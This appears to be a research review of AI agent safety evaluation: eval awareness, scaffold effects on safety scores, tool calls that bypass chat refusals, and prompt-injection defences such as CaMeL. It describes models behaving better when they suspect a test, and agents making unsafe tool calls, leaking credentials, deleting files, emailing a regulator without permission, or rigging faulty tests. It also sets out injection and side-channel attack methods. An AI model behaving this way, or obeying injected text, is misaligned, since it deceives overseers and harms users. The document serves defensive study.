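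The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to explain much of the gap. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test measured respect for warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it measured resistance to prompt injection, in which text in a file or web page is disguised as an instruction from the user. An agent that expects planted instructions has a reason to ignore a warning it finds in a file.

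Those figures are only correlations, so Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the agents. Telling agents that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them the test's correct purpose raised their success substantially, and telling them the wrong purpose lowered it. The test cases match real ones only approximately, and six models from one company is a small sample. Still, the experiment is good evidence that the rate at which agents recognize a test omits the most important thing, which is whether they identify its purpose correctly.

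*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a similar split in Qwen3-32B's responses to dangerous requests. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it thought the user was testing its limits.

### What a clean result is worth now

The worst case for a tester is a model that misbehaves only when it believes the situation is real. Suppose it then fails with probability *p*, never fails when it recognises a test, and recognises a share *r* of *n* test runs. Only (1 − *r*)*n* of the runs contain any information about *p*, so after a clean record the rule of three gives an upper bound of

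*p* ≈ 3 / ((1 − *r*)*n*)

If the model recognises 80% of 300 clean runs as tests, which is within the range that Hsu and Arnesen observed, only 60 informative runs remain and the bound rises from 1% to 5%. If it recognises them all, a clean record sets no bound. A tester who estimates *r* from what the model writes will probably underestimate it and so set the bound too low.

Hsu and Arnesen's models did not fit this worst case, since they behaved better in real use. But a tester who has a clean result and no measurement of this kind doesn't know whether the model behaves worse in real use than in the test. The test was supposed to establish that real use is safe, so this is a failure of construct validity.

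Bad results can also mislead, because a model may do something harmful when it thinks the consequences are imaginary. In AISI's incident, Mythos 5 seems to have mistaken real developers for part of the exercise. That doesn't lessen the wrong done to them, but it makes the incident weaker evidence about what the model would knowingly do to real people.

When a model may suspect that it is being tested, comparisons between two versions of a test are more reliable than absolute rates. In Liang and colleagues' payment scenario, the agents with and without a note faced the same artificial company, so suspicion should have affected both groups. Suspicion could explain the difference only if the note changed how real the scenario looked.

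Researchers can check whether a model's awareness of a test affects their results. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) measured how openly models' reasoning acknowledged hints about a preferred answer, and compared hints from a user with hints from a tool. When the researchers removed every transcript in which the reasoning showed awareness of a test, the difference between the two kinds of hint shrank by no more than 0.002 for any model. This check misses any awareness that doesn't appear in the reasoning.

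### More realistic scenarios

Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to make tests harder to recognise in Petri, a tool in which one model, the auditor, invents a scenario and plays both the user and the tools for the model under test. In critique refinement, the auditor drafts four versions of each move. In each of two rounds, a copy of the tested model criticises each draft and the auditor revises it. Copies of the tested model then compare the versions in pairs, and the audit uses the one they judge most like real use.

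Their second method, for coding tasks, runs the tested model inside a real scaffold such as Claude Code or Codex CLI, with the usual system prompt and tool definitions. This reverses the 2023 premise, because leaving out the information that the model is part of an agent now makes a test less realistic.

As a measure of realism, the table shows how often the model chose the audit when shown an audit and a real transcript and asked which was more realistic. If it could not tell them apart, the figure would be about 50%.

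| Tested model | Standard audits | With critique refinement | Standard coding audits | In a real scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Using both methods on coding tasks worked better than using either alone, but with either method the stronger models still picked out the real transcript more than nine times in ten. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* suggests one reason. It found that awareness in open-weight models depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. Even an exact copy of Claude Code would therefore not keep a model from recognizing a test if the request was very strange.

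The models behaved differently in the refined audits. In the standard audits, the harmful part of a request was often obvious, and Sonnet 4.6 refused it. In the refined ones, the harm was a small part of routine work, and the model went along with it, often after identifying the problem in its reasoning. GPT-5.5 behaved better in the refined audits, mainly because they no longer created the situations in which it took drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator without permission. Because refinement changed the situations the agents faced as well as how real they looked, the change in behaviour doesn't measure the effect of recognising a test. Refinement also caused some audits to drift from what they were meant to test.

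### Replaying real work

A tester can start from real scenarios instead of inventing them. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI proposed taking a real conversation, removing the last reply and having the new model rewrite it. Li and colleagues tried removing up to nine messages from the end. Which model had written the original conversation still accounted for 8% to 11% of the variation in suspicion scores, about as much as before. Li and colleagues recommend using conversations from the tested model's own family, which is difficult when the developer hasn't released that model yet.

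Replay is harder for agents than for chats. A new model may run a command that the old one never ran, and the tester then has to simulate the result. According to Infobae, OpenAI has warned that a model can notice inconsistencies in such results and realise that the scenario is artificial, even when the conversation came from a real user. Newer models may also detect simulations that older ones did not.

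Replay gives the model tasks that resemble what users really ask for. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* presents it as a better way to estimate how often a model will misbehave after release, since a suite of handwritten tests may be too narrow. It keeps adversarial tests for rare and severe failures, which a sample of ordinary conversations would seldom contain. OpenAI has also turned failures of a long-running agent in internal use into tests, and says that improving on these led to safer behaviour in production. Anthropic builds scenarios from real internal transcripts too. But Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report, as described in Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and it intends to keep other arguments for safety.

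### Measuring the effect of recognition

If testers can't prevent a model from recognizing a test, they can try to measure how much this affects its behavior. With access to the network, they can suppress the internal signals associated with awareness and run the test again. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model then cooperated more with misuse, while its rates of deception and power-seeking changed little. Even with suppression, it misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it. By this account, recognizing the test improved the model's results but was only part of the reason they were good.

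The method assumes that the tester has found the right signals. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring awareness in open models and found that they barely agreed, so suppressing one sign of awareness may leave the others untouched. Qwen3-32B complied more under one interpretation of the test and less under another, so suppression could also mix opposite effects.

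Hsu and Arnesen's comparison with production avoids these difficulties because it measures the gap in behavior directly, and OpenAI has begun to track that gap. But the comparison requires a model already in use and records of situations that closely match the test. It can also find a gap that isn't caused by the model recognizing the test. In an example from *A Framework for Eval Awareness*, a model designs a company's security systems in a test so realistic that it believes the job is real. If the developers then deploy it in a different security role, the test may be a poor guide to how it behaves there.

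## Does safety measured on the bare model carry over to the agent?

Even a model that never suspects a test may behave differently as part of an agent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubted that a bare model's safety scores carry over to agents built on it, but could not settle the question. Studies from 2026 seem to disagree. In one large experiment, two of three scaffolds barely changed the average safety score. In other experiments, models refused harmful requests in conversation but carried out matching requests when they had tools.

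### The same questions in four configurations

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compares six models from different developers: Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. It uses questions from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias with questions about people in a short passage, which sometimes doesn't contain the answer. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A set of sycophancy questions tests whether a model simply agrees with a user who has made their opinions clear. The fourth benchmark combines XSTest and OR-Bench, which mix unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound unsafe, so a model can lose points by refusing too many requests or too few.

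Each model answered the questions directly and in three scaffolds. In the ReAct scaffold, the model could reason over several rounds and use a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of its own prompt. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticised the answer for problems such as bias and factual errors, and the first copy could revise it once. In the map-reduce scaffold, one call split the question into sub-questions, separate "worker" calls each answered one, and a final "reducer" call combined their answers. Each worker received only its own sub-question, while the reducer also received the original question.

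Gringras registered the hypotheses and a 2-point equivalence margin before collecting the data. Later changes included a sixth model and a new set of sycophancy questions. The original questions had turned out to test factual knowledge about AI. A program scored the three multiple-choice benchmarks by comparing the letter the model chose with an answer key. A language model judged the responses to the fourth benchmark, after a program had removed anything that might reveal which model or scaffold had produced them. Gringras analysed 60,112 scored responses in total.

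### A small average and large opposite effects

The safe-response rate was 75.9% with direct prompting, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with multi-agent and 68.6% with map-reduce. The drops for ReAct and multi-agent were statistically significant but were within the 2-point margin, so Gringras counts these scaffolds as equivalent to direct prompting on average. Map-reduce lowered the safe-response rate by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra unsafe response for every 14 questions.

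The next table breaks this down by model. The first three columns of figures give the percentage-point change from direct prompting across all the benchmarks. The last two give the percentage of sycophancy questions on which the model did not simply agree with the user.

| Model | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce | Sycophancy questions, direct | Sycophancy questions, map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
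| Opus 4.6 | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 | 49.0% | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 | 34.6% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 | 42.5% | 45.8% |
| Mistral Large 2 | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 | 32.2% | 33.4% |
| Llama 4 | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 | 11.0% | 29.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 | No data | No data |

On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. With about 500 questions in each condition, chance alone would seldom move a model's score by more than 6 points. Yet the average change across the five models is close to zero:

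(−16.8 − 4.2 + 3.3 + 1.2 + 18.8) / 5 ≈ +0.5

Gringras's pooled figure is +0.4, because the models had slightly different numbers of usable responses. It is correct for the five models together, but not useful to someone about to deploy Opus 4.6.

Effects also offset each other across benchmarks. Map-reduce lowered TruthfulQA scores by 19.3 points but raised XSTest/OR-Bench scores by 8.4 points. On XSTest/OR-Bench, GPT-5.2's rate of needless refusals fell from 57.1% to 37.1%, but the share of unsafe requests that Llama 4 refused also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%.

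The multi-agent scaffold's average of −0.8 points also combines gains and losses. The scaffold raised scores on TruthfulQA and the sycophancy questions, but lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions whose passage contained the answer. Of the 12 comparisons between a scaffold and direct prompting on a single benchmark, only four met the 2-point margin, three of them for ReAct. The equivalence therefore holds for this mix of models and questions, but it doesn't show that a given model will keep a given score.

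In the study, the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of scaffold explained only 0.5%. The 0.5% measures the scaffolds' average effects, after gains and losses have cancelled, so it can hide large differences between configurations. For DeepSeek on TruthfulQA, the best and worst configurations were 47.5 points apart.

### How the answer options went missing

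Map-reduce did the most damage on BBQ and TruthfulQA, both multiple-choice benchmarks. To find out why, Gringras recorded what each call received in 150 map-reduce runs. The original question contained answer options in 75 of the runs, but the options appeared in none of the 150 prompts for the first worker, 3 of the 148 for the second and 5 of the 125 for the third. The model had left them out when it wrote the sub-questions, so the workers were answering open questions.

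Suppose a BBQ passage mentions two people and doesn't say which of them is bad at mathematics. The multiple-choice version offers "cannot be determined" as an answer. With map-reduce, a worker looks for the answer in the passage without seeing that option, and may name one of the two people. The reducer sees the options, but it also sees the worker's answer when it chooses. On ambiguous questions like this, DeepSeek's rate of biased choices rose from 2.7% with direct prompting to 28.9% with map-reduce.

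Gringras then added the options to every worker's prompt, with an instruction to consider them, and ran 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions again:

| Model | Safe answers, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
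| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

The missing options therefore seem to account for most of the loss in three models, but none of it in Llama 4. The added instruction may also have contributed to the recovery. A small comparison with DeepSeek on 50 BBQ questions also suggests that missing content contributes to the loss. Gringras's map-reduce scaffold lowered accuracy by 28 points, while a version in LangChain, a widely used framework, lowered it by only 4 points with workers that also see the original question.

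This experiment didn't include the sycophancy questions, so it can't explain why Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 moved in opposite directions. Gringras found a possible reason by searching the sub-questions for the user's politics, values and stated opinions. Opus 4.6 included these details in its sub-questions for 50.4% of the items, and on those it resisted agreeing with the user 18.7% of the time, compared with 46.0% on the rest. Llama 4 did so for only 25.8% of the items. It had also resisted only 11% of the time with direct prompting, which left much more room to improve than to get worse. This analysis was exploratory, and the items on which a model mentions the user's views may be harder.

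Real agents seldom receive multiple-choice options that could be dropped. But a coding agent that delegates work can omit a user's restriction from the instructions it writes for a sub-agent, much as a summary can omit a rule during compaction. In Gringras's scaffold, the program itself passed wording from the system prompt to every worker.

### The same question in two formats

Because of the missing options, Gringras tested how much a question's format matters without any splitting. Five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form.

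| Questions | Multiple-choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

Format alone moved these scores by about 5 to 20 points. One possible reason is that a multiple-choice question shows the model a tempting answer. The sycophancy questions list the opinion that would please the user, and TruthfulQA lists the misconception. For MMLU, seeing the right answer among the options may help a model recognise something it could not recall. The scoring method also changed with the format. A program read the multiple-choice letters, while a language model judged the open answers, so some of each gap could come from a lenient or mistaken judge.

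The format also changed which model looked best. GPT-5.2 scored highest on the multiple-choice sycophancy questions (57.1%), and Opus 4.6 scored highest on the open-ended ones (75.0%).

These gaps alone cannot explain why map-reduce lowered scores. Models did better on BBQ and TruthfulQA when the questions were open-ended, so giving the workers open-ended questions would be expected to raise scores. Scores probably fell because map-reduce still had to end in a multiple-choice answer, which the reducer based on work done without considering the options.

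The wording of a scaffold's internal prompts also had large effects. In another experiment, Gringras kept the number of calls the same and varied how strictly the prompts required the model to check for bias. The mildest wording changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points in every model. The strictest lowered it in all six, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22.0 for Mistral Large 2, largely because models more often answered that they couldn't tell even though the passage contained the answer. A developer could therefore make a scaffold look safe or unsafe on BBQ by rewriting a few sentences. Gringras's results apply to these implementations rather than to ReAct or map-reduce in general.

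### What the scores can support

Bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and over-refusal are proxies for the properties that matter most in an argument about catastrophe. Gringras did not test deception, power-seeking or dangerous cyber abilities. The ReAct result is also weak evidence about working agents. The ReAct agent's three tools were harmless, and the model used one in only about a quarter of the recorded runs. In the other runs, the agent was close to a bare model with a longer prompt.

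Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Without Opus 4.6's results, the map-reduce loss is 5.6 points instead of 7.3, so the main finding doesn't depend on them. But small choices about prompts and answer extraction might still favour Opus 4.6, and an earlier Claude model wrote the sycophancy questions. Gringras asks for an independent replication.

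The study also estimates how reliable a single overall safety score would be. The estimate, *G*, is the share of the variation in models' average scores that comes from stable differences between the models:

*G* = V_model / (V_model + V_error)

V_error is the variation caused by models responding differently to particular scaffolds and benchmarks. A *G* of 1 would mean that models kept their relative positions whatever scaffolds and benchmarks the tester picked. Gringras estimates *G* at 0.251 from only five models, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879, so an overall score might rank models very well or not at all. This uncertainty is a good reason not to base a release decision on an overall score, but it doesn't show that such scores are worthless.

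### Refusals that do not reach the tools

Gringras's scaffolds changed how a model arrived at an answer, but the model could still only answer. An agent with access to a bank account can cause harm without writing a harmful sentence. This difference in the task probably explains most of the gap between Gringras's small average effects and the much larger ones in studies of tool use.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models 384 harmful requests each, in finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request had a chat version and a version with tools, such as one for transferring money or changing a student's grade. Fixed rules identified unsafe tool calls, for example a call without the required approval. Their main measure covers only the requests that a model had refused in chat:

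conditioned divergence = (refused in chat and unsafe with tools) / (refused in chat)

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Conditioned divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of the requests in chat, then made an unsafe tool call for about 150 of those. Command R's low figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the model called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

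The models are fairly small or old, and their scaffold had no memory or planning. The tool version of a request also named specific tools, which the chat version didn't, so some of the gap may come from the wording rather than from access to tools.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested stronger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. They looked for runs in which the model refused but also made a forbidden tool call. Even when the system prompt told the agent to verify that each action was authorised, this happened in 219 of roughly 4,500 runs. The share of refusals accompanied by a forbidden call ranged from 1.0% for Claude to 31.3% for DeepSeek. When the system prompt encouraged tool use instead, the share for GPT-5.2 was 79.3%.

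Some of these cases are milder than they sound. Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the agent's final message for refusal, so an agent could have opened private records it had no right to see but then declined to pass them on.

With a neutral system prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, and the other models did so in 21% to 33%. Cartagena and Teixeira attribute most of this difference to Claude's reluctance to use tools, since it made no tool call in 74% of runs. When they counted only runs with at least one call, every model avoided forbidden calls in 11% to 24% of them. But in most of their scenarios, any call to a tool that accessed data was forbidden. A model that made no call may therefore have correctly refused, and excluding those runs removes most of its correct decisions. This makes the adjusted figures weak evidence that Claude was no safer than the others.

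These results agree with Gringras's on one point: models differ greatly in how much the text around a request affects them. The instruction to verify authorisation raised GPT-5.2's rate of safe runs from 31% to 73%, but Claude's only from 80% to 95%. Safety instructions reduced conditioned divergence in all five models that Gupta and colleagues tested, but the drop was from 25% to 3% in Gemma and only from 25% to 23% in Mistral.

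### Refusal inside the network

Gupta and colleagues also investigated why refusals fail to carry over. They recorded each model's internal activity just before it responded to harmful and harmless chat requests, then took the difference between the average activity for each group. This difference defines a direction in the network's activity, and the strength of the "refusal signal" for a new request is how far the request moves the activity along that direction.

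The signal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. In all five, a weaker signal predicted unsafe calls, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.86. Gupta and colleagues then restored the signal to its strength in the chat version. Depending on the model, this prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, mostly because the model stopped calling tools altogether. Strengthening the signal enough to prevent nearly all unsafe calls also suppressed harmless tool use or degraded the output.

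A weakened refusal signal is therefore part of the explanation, but the identified direction doesn't simply turn refusal on or off. Removing it from Qwen and Gemma made those models refuse harmful chat requests more often.

### One model in three scaffolds

In *CLAWSAFETY*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose users ask for nothing harmful. The agent does ordinary office work, and a harmful instruction or false claim reaches it through a workspace file, an email or a web page. Most of the tests used OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can read a user's files, handle email and run code. The researchers kept harmful actions inside a sandbox and counted an attack as successful only if the agent fully completed the harmful action.

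Across 120 cases in OpenClaw, attacks succeeded 40.0% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 55.0% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 60.8% against Kimi K2.5, 67.5% against DeepSeek V3 and 75.0% against GPT-5.1. Sonnet 4.6 never sent credentials to an outsider or took a destructive action such as deleting production files, while GPT-5.1 did so in 60% to 63% of the relevant cases. However, the benchmark has only 15 cases of each kind, so Sonnet's true failure rate could be as high as about 18%.

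Wei and colleagues then ran Sonnet 4.6 in two more scaffolds. Nanobot is a lightweight alternative to OpenClaw, and NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox that restricts file and network access. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Scaffold | Workspace file | Email | Web page | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 55.0% | 45.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| NemoClaw | 58.3% | 58.3% | 20.8% | 45.8% |
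| Nanobot | 50.0% | 62.5% | 33.3% | 48.6% |

They conclude that safety is a property of the model and scaffold together. That may well be true, but these figures are weak evidence for it. A rate of 33.3% is impossible with the full 40 cases per column. The rates for NemoClaw and Nanobot fit 24 cases per column, or 72 overall. If so, the 95% interval for the difference between Nanobot and OpenClaw runs from about 6 points lower to 23 points higher. If the 72 cases left out some of the benchmark's five professions, the choice of cases could also have caused the difference, because attacks succeeded much more often in some professions than in others.

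Tests of one model also cannot show whether other models would react differently to the same scaffolds. The best evidence that a scaffold can help one model and harm another still comes from Gringras, who ran every model in every scaffold but used multiple-choice questions rather than agents with dangerous tools.

Wei and colleagues also present their results as a failure of models that refuse harmful requests in chat. But their comparison of models and scaffolds has no chat condition, and the users in their cases never make harmful requests. The cases test whether an agent notices that an instruction came from someone other than the user, or that a claim in a document is false. A model could be excellent at refusing harmful requests from its user and still be poor at noticing either of these.

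Attacks also succeeded more often in longer conversations. In a sample of eight financial cases, the success rate against Sonnet 4.6 was 50.0% in conversations of 10 turns and 77.5% in conversations of 64. A test with one question and one answer cannot reveal this effect. The absolute rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, though, because Wei and colleagues kept refining the attacks until they worked.

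### Training models to refuse actions

If refusals fail to carry over because developers taught them mainly through chat, training on agent tasks should help. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) trained models to plan, check whether the next step is safe, and then either act or refuse. This reduced harmful behaviour by up to 50% without making the agents worse at harmless tasks. *AgentAlign* (2025) reports that safety training for agents raised refusal rates by up to 60 to 70 percentage points for social harms such as harassment. Both are best-case figures, but they suggest that how well safety carries over depends partly on what developers train models to do.

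*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that refusal is the wrong goal for actions. The harm in a text can be judged from the text itself, but the harm of an action depends on whether the agent had the authority to take it. The same bank transfer could be a payroll run or a theft. The paper concludes that the model lacks the information to tell them apart, so training cannot make its actions safe and something outside the model has to enforce limits on them.

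The bank transfer is a good example, but the conclusion goes too far. A scaffold can give the model information about its authority, as Codex CLI does when it lists the folders the agent may write to. Safety instructions also made every model safer in both Gupta and colleagues' tests and Cartagena and Teixeira's, but they did not stop all unsafe calls in any of them.

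## What is guaranteed when limits are enforced by code outside the model?

When code outside the model enforces a limit, the limit does not depend on how the model behaves. If the program blocks every email to an unknown address, no such email goes out. Claims about such limits are therefore the strongest architectural claims, and a developer can check them in the code.

CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") is a good case to examine because several groups have tested and extended it. Debenedetti and others at Google DeepMind introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

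### Why prompt injection is hard to prevent

An agent reading a user's email may find a message that tells it to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and the model may obey. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, attributes this to the way programs build prompts. Programs put the user's request and the text of the email into a single stream, and nobody knows a reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of the stream while treating the rest as data.

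In 2023, Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never receives the emails. A quarantined model reads the emails but has no tools. The program stores the quarantined model's summary under a label, which the privileged model can use to have the program display the summary without receiving the text itself.

This prevents an email from triggering a new action, but the quarantined model can still return false information. For example, an attacker might change the address to which the agent sends a planned email. CaMeL adds a defence against this.

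### One email, step by step

In Willison's example, a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

1. The privileged model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, using only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. The program fetches the latest email, has the quarantined model extract Bob's address, and sends the reminder to that address. The agent has not yet opened any email.
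2. CaMeL's interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores the text in a variable that the privileged model never sees.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and has to return something in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter keeps a record with each value of where it came from and who may read it. Because the address came from the email, its record marks it as untrusted.
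5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that looks at the tool, its inputs and their records, and allows or denies the call. Here, the policies always allow fetching an email, but allow sending one only to a trusted recipient. If the recipient isn't trusted, the program can ask the user to approve the message.

Suppose the email contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The quarantined model may output text that complies, but it has no tools, and the program has no step that forwards anything. If the email instead gives the stranger's address as Bob's, the program will try to send the reminder there, and the policy will block it.

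Bob's real address would fail the same check, because it also came from the email. The policy can't distinguish a real address from a false one, so the agent needs either a list of known contacts or the user's approval.

### What the guarantee covers

Let *q* be the user's request together with other trusted information, such as the tool descriptions, and let *d* be all the untrusted data the agent will meet. The privileged model *M* writes the program *P* from *q* alone:

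*P* ~ *M*(*q*)

CaMeL is designed so that two things then hold for every possible *d*:

- Every tool call the agent makes is one that *P* already provides for.
- For every tool call the agent makes, policy(tool, inputs, records) = allow.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the first property control-flow integrity. It doesn't require any model to recognise an attack, and it covers attacks nobody has thought of yet. But a language model still writes the program *P*, and may write it poorly.

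The guarantee also depends on the interpreter keeping its records correctly. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), there is no mathematical proof that CaMeL's interpreter does so.

### What the guarantee leaves open

Untrusted data can influence which branch of a program the agent takes. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) therefore distinguishes control-flow integrity from data-flow integrity, which requires that untrusted data can determine neither the branch nor the security-critical details of an action.

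The difference matters most for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents. The privileged model can't see the screen, so its programs need branches for whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice that has to be closed. They contained about 40 branches on average, compared with about 4 for CaMeL's programs on simpler office tasks. In one attack, an advertisement contained a fake cookie notice. The agent clicked on it, as its program allowed, and the click led to the attacker's site. Policies are hard to write for these agents because the same click can log a user in or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen.

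Policies can be wrong for simpler tools too. If a policy trusts every address in the company, an attacker with a company account can receive the stolen document. Someone also has to write and maintain the policies, and Willison quotes the CaMeL paper as conceding that this burdens users. The paper also warns that people who must approve too many actions may start approving everything.

Some rules don't fit into a policy for a single call. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team's agent that must eventually resolve or pass on every incident ticket it opens. No individual call breaks this rule. The researchers' extension of CaMeL checks the whole program against such rules before the agent runs it. It caught all seven unsafe programs they wrote to test it, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They chose most of the rules because CaMeL's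 policies can't easily express them, so this comparison doesn't measure how often CaMeL misses dangerous plans in practice.

CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) point out that an attacker may persuade a user to type or paste a harmful instruction. A user can also hand over control by mistake. In one test task, the user asks an agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on this task without policies, the privileged model wrote a loop that could carry out any instructions in the file, and two attacks succeeded that the division between the models should have prevented.

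The agent's answer may be false even if every action it takes is allowed. Tallam and Miller describe a PDF with a hidden line telling the reader to forward the file to an outside address. If the agent repeats this line in its summary, the user may follow it. CaMeL checks what goes into tools, but not whether the text a person reads is true or safe to act on.

Finally, private information can leak through the side effects of permitted actions. If a program contacts a website once for every unit of a secret number, the site's owner can count the visits. Garby and colleagues found a subtler gap in CaMeL's records. In a simplified example, a program sets the variable `rich` to true, then changes it to false if an account balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips that change, so the interpreter never marks `rich` as secret, even though its value reveals that the balance is high.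 A later step that sends an email only if `rich` is true will then pass the check. The privileged model writes the program without reading any emails, so an attacker can't use an email to add this pattern and can exploit the gap only if the program already contains it.

CaMeL's guarantee concerns text from outsiders, but many of the failures in coding agents did not involve outsiders. For example, if a user asks an agent to edit a program, adding a special case to pass a faulty test is a permitted edit.

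### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test CaMeL on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated office, Slack, travel and banking tasks. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file, and a separate list of attackers' goals, such as sending money to the attacker. Pairing the two within each setting gives 629 security cases, in which the attacker's text is planted where the agent will read it.

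Code checks the final state of the simulated accounts, because an attack that fools the agent might also fool a language model acting as judge. The benchmark reports how many tasks the agent completes without attacks, how many it completes under attack without harmful side effects, and how often the attacker achieves their goal.

Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on all 97 tasks, without any attacks. The table combines their results for each setting.

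| Setting | Tasks | Completed | Blocked by a policy | Permitted, but failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 40 | 28 | 7 | 5 |
| Slack | 21 | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| Travel | 20 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Banking | 16 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 97 | 49 | 26 | 22 |

CaMeL completed about half the tasks. Since there were no attacks, all 26 blocks interfered with ordinary requests. A stronger model would probably have written better programs and avoided some of the 22 failures, but its programs would still have had to satisfy the policies. In real use, the program could ask for the user's approval instead of blocking an action, which would save some tasks but interrupt the user more often.

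Garby and colleagues also found, using other models, that CaMeL completes fewer tasks with its policies on. It completed 18 of 48 runs of the banking tasks (37.5%), about half as many as with the policies off. The policies also worked, in that every attack failed in the runs that finished. Garby and colleagues report a similar result for Slack, where CaMeL completed 7 of 21 tasks in another group's test.

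It is harder to say how much of this security comes from the policies. Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 banking attacks by whether the agent's program was likely to contain the tools the attacker needed. In 97 attacks, the program was unlikely to contain them. For example, an attacker cannot get the agent to send money if the user has only asked for a summary of recent payments. Fixing the program in advance is normally enough to defeat such attacks, so only the other 47 seriously test the policies.

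According to Garby and colleagues, two attacks succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation. In one, the user had asked the agent to make a payment using instructions in a file, which the attacker had changed. In the other, the agent quoted a hotel review containing the attacker's text, and AgentDojo's simple text check counted this as a success.

In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), defences that rely on a model's own judgement did less well on unfamiliar attacks. No attack succeeded on selected AgentDojo cases, but attacks succeeded on 7.5% to 20% of newly generated ones. Attacks on CaMeL succeeded in 2.5% of the new cases, but it completed only 27.5% of the tasks. These percentages are consistent with a set of 40 cases, in which 2.5% would be a single successful attack.

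### Buying back some of the lost tasks

The loss of these tasks is partly a deliberate trade for security. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper's statement that its secure designs explicitly prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. An agent that can do whatever a document requires can also carry out any instructions an attacker puts in that document.

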